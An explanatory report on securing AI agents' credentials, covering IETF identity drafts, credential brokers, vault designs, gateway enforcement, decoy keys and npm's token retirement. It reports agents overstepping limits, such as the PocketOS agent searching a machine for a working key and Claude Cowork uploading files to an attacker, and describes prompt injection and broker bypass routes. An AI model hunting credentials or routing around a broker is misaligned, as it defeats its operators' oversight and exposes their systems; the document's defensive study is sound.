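In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and four colleagues (2026) propose applying these methods to AI agents. They treat an agent as an ordinary workload that calls a language model repeatedly, and they argue that existing standards already cover most of what it needs. They work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products built on those standards.

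The July version requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, in a format that includes SPIFFE identifiers. Its credentials must have an expiry date and should be short-lived. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" and forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. Many coding agents break this rule because the model can read the credentials in the .env file.

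An agent can prove its identity with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, but a gateway that decrypts the traffic ends that connection and opens a new one, so the service receives the gateway's identity instead of the agent's. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues therefore also lets agents sign individual requests, which a service can verify even after they pass through a gateway.

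The draft is not yet a standard. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted it, and the IETF's record, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists the working-group document draft-ietf-wimse-aims as its replacement. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change. According to API Evangelist, a site that follows API standards, none of the group's documents had yet become a published standard.

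A common objection is that a workload identity doesn't show what an agent intends to do. South points out that it confirms what a program is, but that an agent's behaviour matters too. If the bug-sorting agent reads a malicious report and starts deleting tickets, its identity stays the same and it still passes every identity check. Kodathala similarly objects that these systems tie identity to a program, session or token rather than to each tool call. Signing individual requests partly answers this, but the signature only identifies the program that sent the request and doesn't show why it was sent.

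A workload identity also doesn't identify the user an agent is acting for. If Ana and a colleague use the same bug-sorting agent, it may have the same SPIFFE identity for both. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that SPIFFE only authenticates programs, and that companies need a separate way to decide what those programs may do. This objection is fair to SPIFFE but applies less to the IETF draft, which combines workload identity with OAuth. The access token identifies the agent as the client and Ana as the user, and the service must consider both. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends the same combination.

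Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect it to be translated into specific permissions before the agent requests access, but their draft doesn't cover how to do this. Suppose Ana tells the agent to "clear up the old bug reports". She might want it to label them, close them or delete them, and each needs a different permission. If the agent's model chooses, a malicious bug report could influence which permissions it requests. The authorization server can refuse permissions that its policy doesn't allow, but if the policy lets Ana's agent delete reports, the server can't detect that she only wanted them labelled.

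## Can an agent work without ever holding a credential?

Even a token that lasts 60 seconds is in the agent's memory for that time, and a prompt injection might lead the agent to reveal it. A credential broker can remove this risk by keeping the real credentials and making calls on the agent's behalf. An agent can then merge code on GitHub without having a GitHub credential, although it still has to prove its identity to the broker. Some brokers give the agent a short-lived token instead, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

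Hartman describes both kinds in Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A), an individual draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026 that no working group has adopted. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In August, the IETF's record still showed only the first version, and no successor seems to have appeared since. Sweeney (2026) proposes a similar but separate design in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, and names CB4A as the most closely related work. Sweeney's draft expires on 29 January 2027.

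### One request through the broker

Hartman's sample request comes from an agent that wants to post a weekly summary in a Slack channel. It goes through five steps:

1. The agent writes a "task request envelope", which names the service, the command, the channel and the scope it needs, and asks for 60 seconds of access. It adds a reason and signs the envelope with its workload identity.
2. The policy decision point compares the request with the company's rules and with the agent's usual behaviour. It can refuse, narrow the scope or ask a person to approve.
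3. If the request passes, the policy decision point signs an approval and sends it to a second component, the credential delivery point.
4. The credential delivery point takes the real credential from an encrypted store, uses it to create a short-lived token, and erases the real credential from its memory.
5. The agent calls the service with the token. When the token expires, the agent has to prove its identity again and make a new request.

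Slack is an awkward example because its tokens last 12 hours or never expire. The broker would have to use the draft's fallback, in which the agent gets a token that works only at the broker, and the broker calls Slack for the agent.

Hartman separates approval decisions from the credentials so that attackers who take over one component don't automatically control the other. The policy decision point never has a credential, so attackers who break into it can't copy any from it. They could still sign approvals for an agent they control and collect a short-lived token each time, but that is slower than copying the whole store. The separation helps much less if they take over the credential delivery point, because someone who has the real credentials doesn't need an approval to use them. Hartman rates a takeover of the delivery point as the draft's only critical threat.

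The policy decision point must ignore the agent's reason, because a misled agent could write a persuasive one. But under the draft, a person asked to approve a request also sees the reason, so a misled agent can still try to persuade them. Hartman nevertheless concludes that ignoring the reason at the policy decision point leaves no risk from false reasons.

### Three ways to give an agent access

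The draft defines three models for what the broker does with a real credential:

| | Broker makes the call | Broker issues a short-lived token | Broker hands over the real key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the draft | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| What the agent holds | Nothing the service would accept | A token that lasts seconds or minutes | The real key, until the broker revokes it |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One request per token | None |
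| Services it works with | Any, if the broker knows the format | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| What a leak from the agent exposes | No service credential | Whatever the token permits, until it expires | Whatever the key permits, until the broker revokes it |
| What happens if it fails | All calls stop | Calls stop as tokens expire | The key may stay valid indefinitely |

Hartman advises against handing over the real key except for old services that leave no alternative. Even for those, the claim that this method works with any service seems too broad, because the broker can schedule a revocation only if the service lets a program revoke keys. A person or program also has to create a new key for the broker for each new task.

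The draft lists the broker as a single point of failure only when it acts as a proxy and makes the call itself. This understates how much the token model depends on the broker. If tokens last 60 seconds and the broker goes down, agents lose access only about a minute later than they would with a proxy.

### Should the broker make the call or issue a token?

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service can issue them. The agent then calls the service directly, so the broker doesn't have to relay every request or parse every API's format. The large cloud providers already issue such tokens at large scale.

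Posta argued in July 2026 that most companies should start with the proxy instead. The draft relies on DPoP, which protects a token only if the service checks the proof. According to Posta, services don't check it for GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys, or the great majority of OAuth tokens for business software. In those cases the agent would hold an ordinary bearer token, and Posta doesn't think an agent should have any reusable secret, even briefly.

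Posta gives no count of the services that check, but the draft largely supports Posta's point, because under its rules the broker makes the call itself whenever a service doesn't support DPoP. If as few services support DPoP as Posta says, most calls would go through the proxy.

Whether it matters that an agent holds a secret, even briefly, depends on what the token permits and how long it lasts. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman gives the example of a 60-second AWS token that can only read server statistics. Such a token isn't worth much to a thief. But AWS's role credentials last at least 15 minutes, so the thief would have about 15 times as long as Hartman suggests.

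The proxy has drawbacks too, though delay is probably a minor one. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) reports a median of 0.309 milliseconds per web request through a broker on the same machine as the agent, compared with 0.160 without it. The test used a local server, so it doesn't show how much delay a broker in another data centre would add. Moving large files is a stronger reason to use tokens, because a proxy has to carry all the data.

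A proxy that supplies the agent's keys also won't work with every API without extra setup. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a proxy that failed to get data from the US Federal Reserve's economic database because it put the key in a request header, when the key had to be in the web address. The researchers count this as a secure failure because nothing leaked, but the agent couldn't do its work.

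Posta has a commercial interest in the answer. He writes for agentgateway, an open-source project, and his articles present a paid edition from the company Solo as a way to implement the proxy model. Hartman appears to have less at stake, although his article promotes courses at SANS, where he teaches. Sweeney also makes the proxy the default and treats direct tokens as a future option for services that add support for them.

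Red Hat's *The last mile* recommends starting with services that can enforce narrow limits themselves, as AWS does with session policies, and using a proxy for the rest. This middle position seems better than either rule. Under it, an agent that copies files between cloud storage accounts would get a token, while one that posts to Slack would go through the proxy.

### The two sign-ins for GitHub

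A proxy can't always create the credential it needs. GitHub won't give the company a token for Ana's account just because the company's identity provider has confirmed her identity. Ana has to approve access on GitHub's page, so Posta's design uses two sign-ins.

The first sign-in is to the gateway. When Ana connects her coding application, it sends her to the company's identity provider. She signs in there, and the application receives a token that identifies her to the gateway. This happens once, before any tool runs.

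The second is to GitHub and starts when the agent first tries to use a GitHub tool. The gateway finds no GitHub token for Ana, so it refuses the call and returns a web address. Ana opens the address in her browser and approves the connection. GitHub sends the access and refresh tokens to the gateway, which stores them under her name and GitHub's. When the agent tries again, the gateway adds the access token to the request and passes the request on. Later calls work without Ana doing anything.

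Neither the agent nor the MCP server handles the second sign-in, and the agent never receives the GitHub token. The refresh token is still a standing credential, but it is now stored in the gateway's database instead of on Ana's laptop. If GitHub supported ID-JAGs, central approval through one could remove the GitHub consent page, but Posta points out that something would still have to store the resulting token.

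The application still holds one credential, the token for the gateway. If this is an ordinary bearer token, anyone who copies it can use Ana's GitHub access through the gateway until the token expires. Sweeney's design ties the equivalent token to a private key. In Jin and colleagues' design, the broker instead uses the operating system to identify the calling process, and each permission works only in the session that requested it. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping the key in a security chip and having a separate program sign for the agent, but nobody has fully built that design.

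### Does the credential really stay out of reach?

Companies already use credential injection. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among those that offer it. Infisical sells a broker, so it benefits from showing that the industry agrees with it.

Command-line tools often read a key from an environment variable. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an agent sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, that contains only a placeholder for the key. Anthropic attaches the real key as a request leaves, and only if the request is going to a domain the customer has allowed. Pluto Security, which reviewed Claude Managed Agents, considers this the product's strongest security feature, but warns that the sandbox can connect to the whole internet by default. An agent that can't send the key could therefore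 still send a customer list to a stranger.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at a healthcare company, where a small proxy runs beside each agent. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, .env files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The proxy also limits the number, size and destination of requests.

Researchers at Corvic, another vendor, tested their company's broker in September 2026. Their code called GitHub without a credential, and GitHub recognised the account, so the broker must have added one. They didn't find the credential in 20 environment variables or 12 common file locations. It also didn't appear in responses from three websites that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 checks passed, but the researchers didn't test redirects, which might send a request and its credential somewhere else.

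Jin and colleagues compared their broker with two set-ups in which the agent had the key. In scripted tests that asked for an API key, both of these set-ups revealed it every time, while the broker never did. This is largely expected, since the broker's design gave the agent no key to reveal. The tests provide little evidence about misuse, because none of the three set-ups made an unauthorised call.

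### Harmful requests that the broker permits

Hartman's article describes a monitoring agent that reads statistics from AWS, queries a database, opens tickets in Jira and sends Slack messages. He writes that an attacker who takes control through a prompt injection gets only the current AWS token and can't reach the other services, because their tokens don't exist yet. That is true if the attacker only copies the token, but an attacker who controls the agent can have it ask the broker for the next one, because the agent still has its own identity and permission to use all four services.

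The Corvic researchers acknowledge this limit. They scored eight threats before and after adding a broker, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connection with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the ranking makes sense because a broker controls who has the key and doesn't stop a prompt injection from changing what the agent asks for.

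The effect may also be hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic notes that after a malicious tool result misleads an agent, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

The best remedy is a narrow rule for each action. Jin and colleagues' broker can limit a permission to one web address, one type of request and a fixed format for the contents. Sweeney's example is an agent that may list and read files in a single Google Drive folder, at most ten times, until a set hour. A rule for the build bot could allow only messages to the builds channel.

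Rules like these can make up for a service's broad tokens. For example, a broker that held Crane's Railway token could have allowed domain changes and blocked volume deletions. This would have helped PocketOS only if the broker had held the only copy of the token.

Writing the rules is a lot of work, because someone has to know which commands each task needs. The rules also don't account for the meaning of a message, so a build bot restricted to the right channel could still post a customer list there. A broker hides its own credentials, but not necessarily others that appear in a service's reply. If the agent fetches an old script from GitHub that contains a password, it may receive the password too.

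### A store worth stealing

If a company's 2,000 employees each connect six services through a broker, the broker stores 12,000 tokens in one place. *Agent Authenticator* points out that secrets in such a store are still bearer credentials. Hartman cites the LiteLLM attack as a reason to build a broker, but LiteLLM is itself a gateway that holds keys for many services, so the attack also illustrates the risk of building one.

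Encryption helps only if the attacker can't also get the decryption key. In August, Posta compared three designs by how much of the store an attacker could read after taking over the program that runs it. In all three, the program encrypts each credential with a separate data key and then encrypts that data key with a master key, so an attacker who copies only the database can't read the credentials.

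| Where the master key is | What attackers who control the program can read | Can the company detect and stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the same computer cluster | Everything, even after they leave | No; decryption leaves no record |
| In a separate AWS key service | Everything they have time to request | Yes, because AWS logs each request and the company can cut off access |
| In the AWS service, with a separate program approving each use | Credentials that employees are using at the time | Yes, and bulk decryption fails |

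Posta says nobody should use the first design in production, yet his sample configuration marks it as the default. The second design is a large improvement, but the attackers might read the whole store before anyone responds to an alert.

In the third design, the program that stores the credentials has no permanent permission to decrypt them. When Ana's agent calls GitHub, a separate program checks her sign-in and a fresh signature from the gateway, then gives the storage program temporary permission to decrypt one of her credentials. Attackers who control only the storage program can't produce the gateway's signature, so they can't decrypt the whole store. If they control both programs, the company has no more protection than in the second design.

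Attackers who stay in the storage program could still collect credentials one by one as employees use them. The third design is also slower and adds another program to protect. Posta has since published a variant because the original doesn't scale well. A company with a few dozen users might reasonably choose the second design with good alerts.

Both Hartman and Posta suggest planting fake credentials in the store. No legitimate agent has a reason to use one, so any attempt suggests a break-in. Hartman would have the broker automatically revoke all access for the agent that tried.

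Companies should be wary of writing their own broker. *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential* (Bhinder, 2026) describes how one company wrote one for its agents. But Anthropic found that the established isolation software in its products held up, while a network proxy it had written itself failed.

### When the broker stops working

The draft requires the broker to issue no credentials if the policy decision point, the credential delivery point, the credential store or the log is unavailable. If each of the four is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four are available about 99.6% of the time. The agents would lose access for about 2.9 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes if the broker depended on only one component.

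Letting requests through unchecked would avoid the interruption, but attackers could then disable the broker's checks by making it fail. Hartman expects people under pressure to work around an outage unofficially, and lists this as a threat. As an official alternative, his draft lets two people jointly authorise emergency access, which expires after 30 minutes by default and requires a review afterwards. It may be hard to find two people at night, but a build bot's message can usually wait until morning.

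### Asking a person first

The draft sorts requests into three tiers by risk. The broker approves routine requests automatically, in under ten milliseconds. For moderate-risk requests, such as those outside the agent's usual pattern, it notifies a person and refuses if nobody answers within five minutes. For destructive or administrative actions, the approver also has to use a passkey or security key rather than a code sent by text message, which attackers can intercept.

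Hartman wants requests to go to the person responsible for the agent, who is most likely to know whether an action is normal. In a large company, a request from a sales agent would go to the sales team's lead instead of a general queue.

The number of requests soon becomes a problem. If 20 agents each make 500 calls a day and the policy sends 1% of them to one person, she gets 100 requests a day, or about one every five minutes in an eight-hour day. Anthropic found with Claude Code that people pay less attention as they see more requests.

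The draft suggests limiting how many requests an agent can send and making approvers pause after several approvals in a row. It also proposes having the broker make a harmless request look suspicious to test whether the approver notices. Hartman offers no evidence that any of this works, and the tests could backfire if approvers learn that alarming requests are often fake. The draft concedes that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

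Reducing the number of approval requests is more promising. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by running it in a sandbox that let it read files and work in its own folder but blocked network access by default. A broker with narrow rules could similarly approve more requests automatically, because each one could do less harm. People would then be asked mainly about irreversible actions.

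Those approvals also need to cover exactly what the agent will do. *Agent Authenticator* proposes that the program holding the keys, rather than the agent, write the summary that the approver reads. A misled agent then couldn't describe a deletion to the approver as routine maintenance, though the approver would still have to understand what the deletion would destroy. The approver's passkey signs only that one action, so the agent can't use the approval for anything else.

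## How can short-lived credentials and the gateway be made compulsory?

An approver can refuse a dangerous request only if the agent sends it to the broker. An agent with an old API key in a .env file can call the API directly, without the approver knowing. To prevent this, a company has to remove something that a direct call needs.

| Control | What it removes | Who has to act | Where it doesn't work |
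|---|---|---|---|
| Network rules | The direct route to the service | The company's network administrators | Laptops outside the company's control; traffic between outside cloud services |
| A locked vault and clean machines | The usable credential | Whoever runs the vault and the machines | Tokens that outside vendors store |
| Conditions at the service | The service's willingness to accept a call by any route | The service's provider, then the customer's administrator | Services that offer no such setting |

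### Closing the route

On a developer's laptop, a firewall rule that lets only the broker connect to Slack would also block the developer's Slack app. The company therefore has to separate the agent's traffic from the developer's, for example by running the agent in a container with its own network rules.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards institute, recommends containers or similar restrictions for agents on people's own machines. It warns that an agent running under the user's account can impersonate the user. A container also limits which files the agent can read, so it can both block the route around the gateway and hide old keys.

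Network rules can't stop an agent from misusing a destination they allow, as when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account.

### Removing the credential

Restricting access to the vault is easier than removing credentials from the machines where agents run, because only the broker needs to read the vault. McDaniel points out that a carefully limited agent identity restricts only part of what an agent can do, since keys in .env files and logs, as well as signed-in command-line tools, let it act as someone else.

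Deleting a key from a file may not remove it from the project, because Git keeps earlier versions. Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian's researchers planted credentials in old commits and side branches, as well as in current files, when they tested a version of ARTEX on a simulated repository. Revoking a key is more reliable than hunting for every copy, because no copy works after the key is revoked.

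### Setting conditions at the service

Since December 2022, publishers on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, have been able to limit some tokens to chosen network addresses (GitHub, *Limit scope of npm tokens with the new granular access tokens*, 2022). A publisher could limit a token to the server that builds its releases. A thief couldn't then use a stolen copy from another address, but malware on the build server could still use the token.

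Restricting credentials to certain IP addresses works best when the broker makes every call, because the calls then all come from a few known addresses. If agents call the service directly with short-lived tokens, the service has to check who issued the token instead. Hartman sketches a future format that would let a service verify that a token came from the company's broker, but services would have to add support for it.

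Conditions enforced by the service are the strongest of these controls because they apply wherever a credential is used, whether by a thief, an AI vendor's servers or an agent in the office. But a company can't build them itself, and they make the broker compulsory only if the service stops accepting other credentials. OpenAI and Anthropic now accept workload identities, but if a customer adopts them and leaves an old API key active, the key can still be used to bypass them.

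### The bypass rules in CB4A

Hartman devotes a section of the CB4A draft to bypass. He compares it to employees getting around cloud access security brokers and draws three lessons from those products.

One requirement is that agents have no access to the real credentials. The agent's environment must not have a network connection to the vault, permission to read secrets or access to files that contain them. Only the credential delivery point may open the vault.

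Hartman also wants the network to force agents through the broker, because he considers it "insufficient" to rely on their cooperation. A compromised agent will try to call services directly if nothing stops it. He suggests three methods:

- Firewall rules can block direct connections from agents to the services that the broker handles.
- A small proxy beside each agent can intercept its outgoing calls and forward only those with a token from the broker.
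- The company's name server, which translates a service's name into a network address, can return the broker's address instead.

The name server is the weakest of these, because a program that already has the service's real address doesn't need to look it up.

Finally, Hartman recommends monitoring, because some attempts may still succeed. McDaniel recommends sandboxes and "deterministic hooks", which are fixed checks on what enters the agent, what it touches and what leaves it.

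Hartman rates broker bypass as a high-severity threat and describes two ways it could happen. An agent might reuse a token from an earlier, legitimate request to call the service directly, so the broker would not log the call. Or it might find a credential in an environment variable, a settings file or the memory of another program on the same machine.

The direct call in that first scenario is hard to distinguish from normal use. Under Hartman's preferred token model, legitimate calls also go directly to the service, so a firewall that blocked direct calls would block them too. The small proxy avoids this conflict, but it must recognise the broker's tokens, which may look like any other AWS or GitHub token.

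The draft makes only the vault rule mandatory. It recommends network enforcement and monitoring, but its three capability tiers, which list the features a company should add as its broker matures, don't include blocking direct calls or comparing logs. A company could complete all three tiers and still leave its agents able to make direct calls.

Hartman admits that the risk remains on machines with broad network access, such as shared development machines without containers. This weakens his claim that the design has the same security properties at every scale, from one home computer to a large company. On a home computer, the agent and the vault may run under the same user account, and the owner is unlikely to set up separate network rules.

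### Comparing two logs

Comparing totals gives a bypass rate, but a company has to match individual calls to find out which credentials went around the broker. Suppose the broker makes every Slack call itself and is the only program with tokens A and B. One morning's records might look like this:

| Slack's log | Token | Broker's log | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:05, post in #builds | A | 09:00:04, post in #builds | Normal call |
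| 09:12:32, read #bugs | B | 09:12:31, read #bugs | Normal call |
| 09:40:17, post in #general | C | No entry | Someone used a token the broker doesn't manage |
| 10:05:11, post in #builds | A | 10:05:10, post in #builds | Normal call |
| 10:05:14, post in #builds | A | No entry | The broker retried without logging it, or someone copied token A |
| No entry | None | 10:20:40, post in #builds | The call failed, or Slack's entry is late |

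Slack recorded five calls, and three match the broker's log. One or two of the five therefore bypassed the broker, a rate of 20% or 40%. Token C is probably an old key in someone's settings, so the company should find its owner and revoke the key. The unexplained use of token A may be more serious, because a thief could have got that token only from the broker.

Matching by time is unreliable when dozens of agents post within the same few seconds. A token identifier in both logs would make the match much more certain. The sample log entry in Hartman's draft records the agent, service, action and time, but no token identifier, so a company would have to add one. The identifier should be a reference number or fingerprint rather than the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could use a token recorded there.

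If the broker issues tokens instead of making the calls itself, one entry in its log may correspond to 40 calls in the service's log, so the company has to check that each call used a token from the broker. This check finds old keys that are still in use, but a harmful call made with a properly issued token would look normal.

The comparison also needs a detailed log from the service, and it finds a bypass only afterwards. A nightly check would be many hours too late for an ARTEX attack that takes five minutes. Companies are often slow even after they notice a problem. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 24% took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. The Alliance recommends that companies approve in advance the automatic revocation of credentials that show clear signs of exposure. An unmatched call isn't a clear sign, because it might come from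 a legitimate payroll job that nobody has moved to the broker.

### Decoy credentials

The use of a decoy credential is a clearer sign. Hartman recommends detecting it at the services as well as in the vault. A company could put a fake AWS key in a developer's .env file and set an alarm to go off if anything tries to use it. A thief would set it off, and so would an agent that searched the machine for a working key, as the one at PocketOS did.

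If a thief finds m working credentials and d decoys and tries them in random order, the thief uses an average of m/(d + 1) working credentials before reaching a decoy. With four working credentials, that average is two if there is one decoy and one if there are three. Decoys therefore limit the damage but usually don't prevent it.

Decoy credentials also work only if someone tries to use them. In the OSWorld 2.0 test, the agent printed a file of planted credentials but ignored them, so an alarm on their use would not have gone off. That is the right result for an agent that only looks, but a thief who recognised the decoys would also go undetected. A company should tell its security team where the decoys are, because a tool that checks whether the secrets it finds still work could set off the alarm.

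### How to retire fixed keys

A company has to know which standing credentials it has before it can end them. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) presents a list by Roy Katmor, whose company sells identity software. For each agent, he would record its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, everything those credentials permit, and what the agent actually does. The last two are the most useful, because an agent whose recorded purpose is sorting bug reports may hold a token that can also delete them.

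A company shouldn't wait for a complete inventory before banning new fixed keys. If it has 500 such keys and retires 50 a month, removing them all takes ten months. If employees create 20 new ones a month in the meantime, it takes almost 17.

Every remaining key needs an expiry date and a team that owns it. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that teams justify each renewal and that companies decide in advance who may revoke a key. It also suggests that companies investigate any key of unknown origin. Oasis Security, which paid for the Alliance's survey, has a commercial interest in this work, but the steps don't require its products.

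Revoking a key is safer in stages. Where a service allows it, an administrator can disable the key for a while before deleting it, and re-enable it if something breaks. The waiting period has to be longer than the gap between uses, because a key used only for a quarterly report can look abandoned for almost three months.

Some old services accept only a fixed key. The company can record an exception with an owner, a reason and an end date, and keep the key in the broker. If an agent has to be given the real key, Hartman's draft requires the broker to flag this in the log. Emergency access needs a similar record, or people will keep a key of their own for the next outage.

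### How npm forced the change

GitHub, which runs npm, has imposed many of these steps on everyone who publishes there. The changes followed the Shai-Hulud attack, which used authentication tokens to spread, according to heise online's *After major attack*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens last 7 days by default, down from 30, and at most 90 days, where there had been no limit |
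| November 2025 | Publishers can no longer create "classic" tokens, an older kind; existing publishing tokens of the newer kind expire by 3 February 2026 |
| 9 December 2025 | GitHub revokes all classic tokens; signing in now gives a session of two hours |
| 31 July 2026 | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers to a package |
| January 2027 (planned) | Those tokens can no longer publish directly |

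GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) explains that the company phased in the changes to give publishers time to adapt. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set 19 November as the last day for classic tokens, but the company didn't revoke them until 9 December, 60 days after the October announcement.

The revocation caused some automated builds to fail. CircleCI, a company that runs such builds, wrote the support page *npm is seeing error code E401 / 401 unauthorized from NPM registry* for affected customers. CircleCI offered them new tokens, which they would have to track and replace themselves, or "trusted publishing", which uses a workload identity instead of a stored token. But when it wrote the page, CircleCI was still working to become an approved system for trusted publishing.

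GitHub also made a concession by temporarily restoring an old way of signing in, mainly for users of early versions of Yarn, another tool for installing packages (*npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Sessions created that way also last two hours.

A larger concession was a token option that lets automated jobs publish without a second factor. By July, GitHub was withdrawing it, as The Hacker News' *npm 12 disables install scripts* (2026) reports. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could use one of these tokens to create more, so revoking the stolen one might not have ended the thief's access. Under the January plan, such a token will be able to read private packages and submit a new version, but a maintainer will have to approve it with a second factor.

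The limits don't eliminate standing credentials. A 90-day token stays valid between releases, and according to ApostropheCMS's *npm cheat sheet*, written for publishers after the change, tokens that can only read packages may still have long lifetimes. GitHub's December and July announcements give no figures for thefts before and after the limits. The clearest effect so far is that every classic token stopped working at once, including any that thieves had stolen but not yet used.

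Other platforms have mostly offered a replacement without withdrawing the old method. The model providers that accept workload identities are one example.

### What NIST recommends

NIST has published several documents on this subject in 2026, and none of them requires companies to do anything.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) requests comments on a possible project. It lists standards the project might use, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, but is mostly questions, such as how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The project would cover agents inside organisations, not unknown agents from outside, and would produce a practice guide based on working examples.

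NIST received more than 600 responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, still describes the project as planned.

The blog post *Back to the Future* draws on those comments and argues more clearly against giving agents static keys or long-lived tokens. It warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find an orphaned credential and use it to gain more access. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. These posts are non-binding advice.

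The most specific document covers tokens in general: the final guidelines on protecting them that NIST (2026) wrote with CISA and announced on 15 September. In *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*, Mascellino (2026) reports that access tokens should last no more than an hour, each must name the service it is for, and nobody may write tokens to logs. The guidelines apply to the signed tokens that agents use, but they don't cover the wider risks of agents' access, for which the two agencies are still developing guidance.

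Mascellino also reports that following the guidelines is voluntary, although they often use the word "must". To follow the one-hour limit, Slack would have to shorten the lifetime of its access tokens from 12 hours to one hour or less. But the limit covers only access and identity tokens, so refresh tokens could still provide standing access.

### Do strict rules drive people to unofficial keys?

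Security teams often hear that people will work around the official way if it is slow, and Hartman expects them to do the same during an outage. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

The objection is strongest against a ban with no replacement. If a developer needs a database today and the broker won't support it until next quarter, she will probably paste a key into her settings. The company is then worse off than before the ban, because the key is also missing from its inventory.

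People have less reason to avoid the secure method when it takes less work. An npm publisher who accepts the default token lifetime has to replace the token 52 times a year, or about four times with the 90-day maximum. Trusted publishing leaves no token to replace, so once the build system supports it and someone has set it up, a publisher has little reason to go back to managing tokens.

A ban is also harder to evade when the service itself enforces it. If a company bans fixed Slack keys but Slack still issues them, an employee can quietly create one. When npm revoked its classic tokens, it stopped accepting them, so no publisher could keep using one. Companies should disable key creation in a service's own settings where possible and rely on written policy otherwise.

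Some services will still let people create keys, and the company can't prevent it. For these services, it makes sense to grant temporary exceptions quickly and to treat an unofficial key, the first time, as a sign that something is missing. If three teams ask for an exception for the same database, the broker should probably support that database.
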